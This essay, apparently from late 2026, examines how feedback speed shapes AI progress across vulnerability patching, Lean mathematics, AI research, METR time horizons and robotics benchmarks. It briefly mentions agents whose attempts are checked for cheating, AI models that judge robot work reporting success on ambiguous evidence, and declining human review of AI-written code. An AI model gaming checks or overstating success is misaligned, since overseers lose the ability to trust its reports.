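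In 2026 AI changed the search for software flaws much more than it changed the rest of computer security. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned in April that the newest models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit a flaw from months to hours. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) gives an example from the security company Chainguard, which says its own tool confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run.

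For a defender, finding a flaw is only the first step in the loop. Someone must then confirm that it is real, tell the software's maintainers, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of this process for the open-source flaws that its models find. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent to be real, so false alarms do not explain the backlog. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many of them without outside review, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. About three-quarters of the candidates had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor reported to maintainers. The company calls human review the rate-limiting step.

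VulnCheck, a security company that compared Anthropic's published records with other evidence, agrees that AI is very useful for finding flaws but sees many discrepancies in the data. The exact counts therefore deserve some caution, but the general pattern does not depend on them. Firms told the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, that AI was helping to uncover flaws faster than they could respond, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

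Serious flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found took an average of two weeks to patch, according to the company's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). That average is probably too low because it leaves out flaws that had not yet been patched. At the time of the report, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

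Much of the delay seems to come from working out what a report means. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. Companies that repair their own code can also move faster than volunteers who receive reports from outside. In three weeks, business customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes their greater speed largely to the fact that they didn't have to coordinate with anyone else.

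Some of the waiting is deliberate. By convention, security researchers withhold the details of a new flaw for 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. This gives users time to update before attackers learn what to look for. A faster researcher would gain nothing by publishing early and would harm everyone else.

Installing patches takes longer still. For flaws that attackers were known to be using, the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026). To speed up patching, the US government ordered civilian agencies in June to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws within three calendar days (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, Reuters). The directive sets other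 deadlines according to risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The three-day deadline does not show how quickly agencies actually comply.

Hurrying also has drawbacks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages in mid-November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere, which suggest that hasty patches were breaking working systems. An organisation that skips its own testing may discover the fault later, when customers can see it.

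Attackers do not need a maintainer's agreement or a tested patch. Heaton quotes an estimate from the security firm Checkmarx that the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days. The figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, the outer loop in cyber operations is far shorter for attack than for defence. If fast agents gravitate towards fast feedback, they would therefore be drawn to attack before defence.

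### Mathematics: checked in a day, understood later

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. People don't have to judge whether the steps follow, though they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, and published the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

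Human readers check proofs much more slowly than proof-checking software such as Lean. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations that referees could not fully check, and the main paper did not appear until 2005. Lean can remove that kind of delay in checking whether a theorem is true.

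Certification does less for a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true or what to do with it. Brunnermeier cites Terence Tao, who calls the problem "proof indigestion": AI is increasingly good at producing and checking proofs but weak at explaining them and working them into textbooks and mature theories. The length of the outer loop therefore depends on the purpose. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified about a day after its release, but it may be years before a new generation of mathematicians can use its ideas.

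Most other research has no equivalent of Lean and depends on human readers from the start. From 1 October 2026, arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. An agent that wrote a paper a day under one name would need 15 months to post one month's work, entirely because there are too few people to look at the papers.

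### AI research: waiting for chips

AI research is entirely digital, but its experiments can take as long as those in a chemistry laboratory. To learn whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train a model with it. If the training requires C operations and the available chips perform R useful operations per second, the run takes C/R seconds, no matter how fast the researcher thinks.

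A cluster that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations per second would finish a small experiment of 10²² operations in 17 minutes and a large training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. These are round numbers for illustration. The small experiment is the inner loop, and it is useful if its result holds at a larger scale. The large run is the outer loop, which shows whether the result holds.

Interleaving helps less here than in the chemist's laboratory, because a training run occupies chips that other experiments need, while a chemist's batch cures unattended and leaves the other equipment free. Ten runs that share a cluster equally each take ten times as long as one run with the cluster to itself. If an AI researcher runs on the same chips, speeding up its thinking takes computing power away from its experiments and slows them down.

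People are a second limit, and here too their involvement seems to be shrinking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, using human review as a rough measure of human attention. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 per cent.

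### The delays side by side

The table lists mathematics and AI research separately, although both are information work. "Measured" means someone recorded the time in at least one real case, which may not be typical. The estimates come from the calculations and examples above.

| Kind of work | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9 to 13 seconds for a check or build (measured, Sumner) | More than 66 hours to merge for the slowest tenth of changes at the 2025 peak (measured, He and colleagues); over two months from merger to general release for Bun (measured) |
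| Finance | Microseconds to react to a price (estimated) | Two weeks to 16 years to tell skill from luck (estimated) |
| Cyber operations | Six hours to find and confirm over a dozen flaws (measured by a vendor) | Two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw (measured, Anthropic); a median of 43 days to install patches (measured by Verizon, quoted by Heaton) |
| Information work: mathematics | One day to certify the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis (measured, Lean and Mathlib communities) | Months to years for mathematicians to absorb a major proof (estimated) |
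| Information work: AI research | Minutes for a small training run (estimated) | Days to weeks for a large training run (estimated) |

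## Have AI agents advanced faster in digital work than in robotics?

AI agents have improved quickly at digital work despite slow reviews, patches and releases. It is harder to show that robots have improved less, because researchers rarely measure progress in the two fields in the same way.

### Time horizons in software

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures an agent's ability by its *time horizon*, the length, in human working time, of tasks that the agent completes with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of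 each task. An agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and human reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human a time t, the agent's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, the task length t at which P is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks β averaged about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of about 2.4 hours.

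The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than the human. The humans start each task with little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. At the time, models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, according to METR (2026). Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by Grid Robotics, puts the doubling time since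 2023 at about four months on METR's revised set of tasks.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added a warning that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Tasks that an agent fails about half the time are the most useful for estimating its time horizon, and the suite has few of these for an agent that passes nearly everything. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that the figures for how long those tasks take humans are more often guesses. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

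The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people.

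Nguyen and Fithian (2026) raise a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily with task length outside that range. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may reflect how little difficulty increases in this range, but the growth from two hours to twelve is outside it.

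On 20 November 2026, METR released a new assessment with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models did worse when a program could not check the answer. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

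Ordinary office work is less tidy than METR's tasks, and the horizons there seem to be much shorter. The commentator Ramez Naam compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reconstructed the METR side from another index of ability, so the ratios are rough. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

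### Paid freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

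The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. It can't keep growing at that rate, since 41.3% can double only once before reaching 100%, and Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. But the index does show that the rapid progress on METR's software tasks was not limited to problems with automatic scoring, because clients' projects have no test suite to pass.

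### The same measure outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the best attempt to put different kinds of work on one scale. Thomas Kwa and his colleague Cheng estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, they assumed the average slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score.

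| Domain | 50 per cent horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use, such as clicking through a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable without further assumptions | About 20 months |

AI agents were worse at computer use than at programming, but improved at a similar rate. If two abilities double equally often, the weaker one stays a fixed time behind. A fiftyfold difference is about 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Computer use is entirely digital, so being digital was not enough to bring it level with programming. Clumsy tools may explain some of the difference. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark,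 more than three-quarters involved clicking in the wrong place.

Self-driving improved more slowly. METR assessed Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, by how long it drove without a disengagement, which is when the system or the driver ends automated driving. An hour without one counted as success at an hour-long task. The 50 per cent horizon is the length of drive the software completes half the time, and if disengagements come at a constant rate, it is about 0.69 times the average interval between them. That horizon grew by 0.6 doublings a year, or about 1.5-fold, whereas an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

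This is the most direct evidence for a gap in the rate of improvement, but it is weak. It covers one company's product and relies on surveys and tracking apps, whose users may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to cope. Task length also means something different for driving. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems are separate, and a ten-hour drive is arguably a series of short drives.

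Time horizons mean little when compared across tasks as different as driving and software work. METR notes that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though METR says it is unclear how to interpret that claim. At 30 miles an hour, each thousand miles would amount to a horizon of about 23 hours. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a software horizon of between half a second and three seconds. Taken at face value, these figures would have put Waymo's cars tens of thousands of times ahead of GPT-2.

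### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Few digital agents have that large a safety record in a job where mistakes injure people.

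Waymo's cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that the company had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which did not yet have a fix.

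Driving is thus a large exception to the claim that AI works on screens but not in the physical world, though it is a single job done in a machine built for it.

### Robots that handle things

In robotics, moving around without hitting anything is much closer to solved than picking things up. Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks in Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, using the best evidence they could find for robots of any shape.

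| Stage in February 2026 | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
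| Pilot deployment | None | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Picking and placing varied items | None | Underwater inspection |

Four of the 14 tasks had reached real use, and three of those were navigation tasks. The fourth was warehouse picking, which roboticists told Rivière and Denain was more than 99 per cent reliable. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves items in and out of storage pods, works at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. The warehouse suits it because people stay out of its area and Amazon can arrange the shelves around it.

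Robots could be just as reliable elsewhere if the task was narrow enough. A system from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4 per cent success and no human help, at about 60 per cent of human speed. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. Most robots were three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain thought speed mattered less than whether a skill transfers to new objects and places, which few demonstrations tested.

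Humanoid robots had similar limits. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two experts whether their flagship robots could handle any set of stairs or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, did not think the problem was totally solved, though a particular staircase would probably be fine. This is a large improvement over a decade earlier, when the leading humanoids fell over constantly, but it still falls short of what a household robot would need.

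Robots did worse in broader tests, failing about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to the Stanford AI Index figure quoted in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). In the same index, AI agents failed roughly one attempt in three (Stanford HAI, 2026). The two rates come from unrelated tasks, so the difference between them reflects the choice of tasks as much as the robots' performance.

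Even then, there were signs of fast progress in robotics. The designer of a set of robot challenges, which included turning a key and spreading peanut butter, expected them to require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence completed them within months using only cameras and human demonstrations. The designer told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible". Rivière and Denain put average reliability on those tasks at around 52 per cent, with under nine hours of task-specific data for most of them.

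### Autumn 2026: general models at the controls

Most of those robots ran on *trained policies*, neural networks that learn from robot data to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In autumn 2026, researchers began to connect general models to robots through a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, observations and checks. The model looks at the scene, chooses an action, sees what happened and tries again, much as it would when code fails a test.

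On several simulated benchmarks this worked better than the policies. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Simulated benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120 | 66.3 to 74.8% | 51.0% |
| RoboMME, which tests memory | 92.1% | 60.8% |
| LADDER, which tests longer tasks | 62.0% | 29.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, which varies familiar scenes | 94.0% | 53.0% |

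The last row is weaker evidence against trained policies than it appears, because Astra called the rival policy as one of its own tools and the two scores come from different set-ups. In several other comparisons, the model had information that the policies lacked, such as a written recipe for the task. Many of the main results also come from only one run or a few.

Anthropic got more mixed results when its Frontier Red Team had models supervise a trained policy. The models performed far better with the policy than by direct control, but the pair usually did somewhat worse than the policy alone. The best supervisors closed most of that gap, and the strongest models already helped on tasks the policy could not do alone. Differences in model strength may explain some of the disagreement. On EmbodiedSkillBench, restricting OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to ready-made skills raised its success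 rate from 11 to 63 per cent. The same restriction lowered Astra's from 92 to 61 per cent, and Astra recovered to 85 per cent once it could decide which skills to use.

Scores stayed low on benchmarks that covered a wider range of settings. Astra completed 19.0 per cent of RobotWorld, whose settings range from a workbench to the outdoors, and none of its 11 locomotion tasks. On HumanCLAW, where a simulated humanoid moves through houses, the best of nine models found its target in 64.9 per cent of attempts but completed the task in only 16.8 per cent.

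### One model, scores from 22 to 85 per cent

Scores on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of tasks at a robot's workstation, can depend heavily on the test conditions. Different teams reported six scores for Astra within about two months.

| Astra's score | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 22.5% | One run, recipes from the benchmark's wiki, direct control of the robot's hand |
| 37.8% | The same recipes, experience from practice scenes, more reasoning effort |
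| 46.9% | Official evaluation, with tools built on the benchmark's own tasks |
| 69.9% | A later version of that system with a few general tools and no task-specific input, scored by its developers on public test layouts |
| 81.9% | Worked demonstrations in the prompt and up to ten times the step limit |
| 85.0% | The 69.9% system with about a page of guidance for each task |

The teams all used the same model but changed its tools, the number of steps it could take and the information it had about the tasks. Guidance alone accounts for the difference between 69.9 and 85.0. Extra steps can matter more. Another RoboDojo system fell from 47.1 to 1.0 per cent when the OpenRUA team recounted its results under the benchmark's step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes came after that limit. The same team found that hiding success signals, which a real robot would not receive, cut one system's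 average score from 83.2 to 63.5.

Astra's lowest score was higher than those of all 40 public policies at the time, although Astra had the recipes. A model from the previous generation scored 0.88 per cent with the same interface, so the score rose 25-fold in one generation under nearly matched conditions. This is better evidence of fast progress than the rise from 22 to 85, much of which came from changing the test.

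Nearly all of this happened in simulation, often with the simulated world paused while the model computed its next action. A robot in a real kitchen has to act while its surroundings keep changing.

### What robots can do unsupervised

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes measuring progress by how much responsibility a robot can handle alone. It defines four levels: a *primitive*, such as picking up a cup; a *task*, such as making and serving coffee; a *workflow*, such as preparing breakfast for four; and a *role*, such as looking after a household's breakfasts every day.

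Robots can now perform basic actions and complete tasks in places that nobody has set up for them. Sunday Robotics reports 99.1 per cent success at folding laundry in homes its robot had not seen, and Figure AI has shown a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes. Epoch still graded laundry as being at the laboratory stage in February, so Sunday's result suggests real progress within the year, though the figure is the company's own.

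Robots have barely begun to handle workflows. The first examples are demonstrations by single companies, such as one in which a Dyna Robotics robot worked in a laundry room for an hour. In simulation, a robot with lasting memory has performed a series of tasks for more than three hours. Nobody has reported a robot that holds a role in an ordinary, changing environment without people correcting its work. An automated materials laboratory ran for 17 days, but in a structured setting, and other scientists disputed whether the materials it made were new.

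Software agents are further along the same scale. The 64 copies of Claude that translated Bun divided up thousands of interdependent repairs over 11 days. That looks like a workflow, although an engineer supervised them. But agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which are mostly tasks.

### A gap in level, and perhaps in rate

Digital agents can complete much longer tasks than robots that handle objects. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best software horizons were measured in hours. A year later, the longest physical workflow in Grid Robotics' survey of real robots lasts an hour, compared with a working week for software. The gap on the benchmark figures is likely to be more than 40 to 1, because most robots are slower than people, so an hour of robot time is probably less than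 an hour of human work, and a demonstration shows only that something worked once. If software horizons in real offices are 30 or 40 times shorter than METR's, as Naam's comparison suggests, much of that lead would disappear outside the benchmark, unless robots' horizons shrink just as much outside demonstrations.

Software agents are also judged by a looser standard of reliability. METR's headline horizon requires success only half the time, while warehouse operators want more than 99 per cent. If METR's curve is extended with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of about three and a half minutes at 99 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because METR warns that nobody can measure a 99 per cent horizon without a far larger benchmark. But the gap between a programming agent and a warehouse arm that picks an item every few seconds and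 almost never drops one may be smaller than it appears from their headline figures.

The gap in rate of improvement is less certain. Digital agents were probably improving faster up to 2025, since Tesla's doubling time was 20 months, compared with two to six months for software and reasoning. Computer use was far behind programming but improving about as fast, so a low level does not imply a low rate. No one has yet published a comparable series for robots that handle objects. Astra's jump on RoboDojo was as steep as any in software, but one jump between two generations of models cannot establish a doubling time. Grid Robotics recommends measuring robot tasks by how long a skilled person would need, as METR does for software. A few years of such measurements on real robots would show whether physical work is catching up or staying the same distance behind.

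## Is slow feedback the cause of the gap?

Slow feedback may partly explain why robots lag behind programming agents, because robots have to wait for physical events and programming agents mostly don't. Other differences between the two kinds of work would hold robots back even if physical results arrived instantly.

### Four advantages of software

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the fullest rival explanation. It attributes the success of digital agents to four conditions that software meets, and argues that the physical world weakens all four.

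| Condition | Software | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Native interface | The agent reads files and logs as text and acts by writing text | Sensors give a partial, noisy view, and cameras don't show force or friction |
| Automatic verification | Compilers and tests return quick, repeatable verdicts | Someone has to observe the outcome and judge it, sometimes more than once |
| Abundant data | Decades of public code and discussion | People have to operate robots to produce data, and data on touch are scarcest |
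| Cheap environments | Engineers can copy and reset a test environment and run thousands at once | Resetting a real scene takes time and often a person |

Physical work also adds deadlines, irreversible errors and wear. The scene keeps changing while a robot plans its next move. A smashed plate can't be restored the way an earlier version of a file can. Motors heat up and voltage sags, so the same command can produce a weaker or later movement after a few hours of use. In one experiment that the review cites, researchers altered only the hardware and set-up of simulated robots, including camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. The most severe changes reduced the combined success rate of eight trained policies from 93.2 to 50.9 per cent.

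*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of what changes when an agent moves from operating a computer to operating a robot. The agent sees only part of the scene, can't simulate it fully, can't undo its actions, must keep up with events and often can't verify the outcome. Of these, only keeping up with events is directly a matter of time. For example, a robot that can't feel whether a plug is fully in its socket would still have that problem if it could insert the plug a thousand times faster.

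### The verifier's rule

Automatic verification matters because of how AI models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, drew a general rule from this in 2025: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls the two "proportional", which is loose, since verifiability has no unit, but he breaks it down into five properties:

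- people agree on what a good solution is;
- it takes only seconds to check one;
- it is possible to check many at the same time;
- the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

A sudoku is hard to solve but trivial to check. Anyone can propose a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

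Wei argues that a neural network learns through many small adjustments. When checks are quick, plentiful and accurate, it can make a great many adjustments and learn a lot from each. As evidence, he observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is weak support because, as he also says, a hard-to-score benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, and there is no comparable set of hard-to-score benchmarks on which AI has done badly. METR's finding that the newest models did worse when a program could not check their answers is better evidence.

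The verifier's rule overlaps with the slow-feedback explanation. Quick checking is one of the five properties, and Wei calls speed of iteration the reason digital progress has been so much faster than physical progress.

However, the feedback delay, F, includes more than the time it takes to check a solution. A person can see at a glance whether a shirt is folded, but in training, F also includes the minute it may take to fold the shirt and the time needed to crumple it again for the next try. Many household tasks are therefore quick to check but have a long F. They are also hard to check at scale, since a person can't glance at a million shirts. AI models that judge robots' work from images tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*.

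### Seven hours of motion in a year

Feedback speed also overlaps with the supply of data and the cost of environments. The review's example is DROID, a dataset of robots handling objects, which 50 people on three continents took twelve months to collect. Its 76,000 trajectories, or recorded attempts, total about 350 hours. By comparison, OpenAI trained an early version of its programming model Codex on code from 54 million existing public repositories.

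DROID's average attempt lasted about 17 seconds, and the dataset contains seven hours of robot motion per collector. The collectors therefore spent most of the year on something other than waiting for the arm to move, presumably setting up and resetting scenes, discarding bad attempts and doing other work. An arm that moved twice as fast would have saved each collector only a few hours.

Some of the slowness comes from the controls. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes people steering a simulated arm to targets of different sizes, with added delays of up to 200 milliseconds. With extra delay, operators overshot, waited to see where the arm had gone and then corrected it. The delay hurt performance most when the targets were small.

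That paper draws on hundreds of thousands of hours of real-robot data, hundreds of times as much as DROID. Companies can grow their datasets this quickly because the attempts don't depend on one another, so they can buy more robots, hire more operators and record them all at once. Slow feedback loops make robot data expensive, but they don't firmly limit how fast it can accumulate.

The same trade-off applies to learning by trial and error. With N copies of an environment and a delay of F seconds per attempt, including the reset, a learner gets 86,400 × N/F attempts a day. Suppose a skill requires a million attempts. If each attempt takes a minute, one robot would need 1.9 years and a thousand robots would need about 17 hours. A thousand software environments with one-second tests would need about 17 minutes.

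With equal numbers of robots and software environments, software is 60 times as fast, purely because its loop is shorter. If a robot also costs 1,000 times as much to run, a fixed budget buys 60,000 times as many attempts in software. The shorter loop contributes a factor of 60, and the lower running cost contributes a factor of 1,000. The costs are invented, but they illustrate how the price of copies can matter more than the length of each loop.

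### Walking in twenty minutes

Simulation makes physical practice quick and cheap, so it can partly test whether slow feedback causes the gap. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recounts that in 2022 Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated robots in parallel, and a four-legged robot learned to walk on uneven ground in about twenty minutes. If 4,000 robots each practised at normal speed for twenty minutes, they would collect about 56 days of experience in total.

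Walking is as physical as folding laundry, so the result is strong evidence that machines don't have to learn physical skills slowly. But it can't show that speed made the difference, because a simulator also provides free copies, instant resets and an exact record of whether the robot has fallen, which are software's other advantages.

Simulators can give robots fast feedback, but that feedback isn't always accurate. They reproduce the motion of rigid bodies well, but they are less faithful for some kinds of contact and have only begun to cover cloth and fluids. They also tend to miss worn gears and weakening motors. Policies trained in a poor simulator often fail on a real robot. For example, a simulation of a shirt can return results in milliseconds and still get the folds wrong, so the robot learns from folds that a real shirt wouldn't make. These weaknesses fit the fact that robots move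 around much better than they handle things.

### Quick results that are hard to use

Fast feedback alone has not made agents as good at using graphical interfaces as they are at writing code. When an agent clicks a button, the screen usually changes within a second or so, and engineers can copy and reset a virtual computer much as they do a programming environment. Yet METR's time horizons were far shorter for computer use than for programming, and agents often clicked in the wrong place.

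Computer use was nevertheless improving about as fast as programming. Perhaps the awkward interface set it back, while quick results and easy copying let it improve as fast as other digital work. Feedback speed would then affect the rate of progress more than the level of ability at a given time. Two domains are too few to establish this, but the pattern would be hard to explain if feedback speed alone determined ability.

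Other digital tasks give fast feedback that doesn't show whether the work is good. Agents now write programs that build three-dimensional scenes, and the rendered picture can look convincing even when objects are in the wrong places. A trading system gets the price immediately, but because of luck, it can take years to tell whether its strategy works. METR's test models could score a philosophical argument without waiting, but they still did it worse than people.

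Digital work with a slow outer loop is a less useful test. It takes a long time to learn whether customers will want a product next year, and the result is hard to attribute to any one decision, so both explanations predict that agents will be bad at this work. A cleaner comparison would use digital tasks with late but clear results, such as forecasting next year's sales.

### Cars with plenty of data

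Self-driving is a physical task, but it has comparatively plentiful data because people produce demonstrations whenever they drive, and cars with cameras can record them. Waymo's driverless taxis suggest that enough data can make up for a lot of slow feedback. But even with plentiful data, Tesla's system improved much more slowly than digital agents did.

One possible reason is that useful feedback becomes rarer as a car improves. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every million miles. At 30 miles an hour, one car would drive for 3.8 years before producing an example, and a fleet of a thousand would take about 33 hours. If the next version is ten times as safe, the fleet has to wait two weeks. Engineers can simulate dangerous situations, but only ones they think of. A programming agent's remaining mistakes also become rarer, but its owner can run a million more tests overnight.

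Self-driving cars generate plenty of data, but feedback on changes to them is slow. Caution also slows their development. A bad software update can injure people, so a company has good reason to test each change for longer than getting feedback requires.

### When the robot waits for the model

The examples so far concern learning, but speed also matters while a robot is working. Current models are slower than the physical world at that stage, contrary to the usual assumption that AI is faster.

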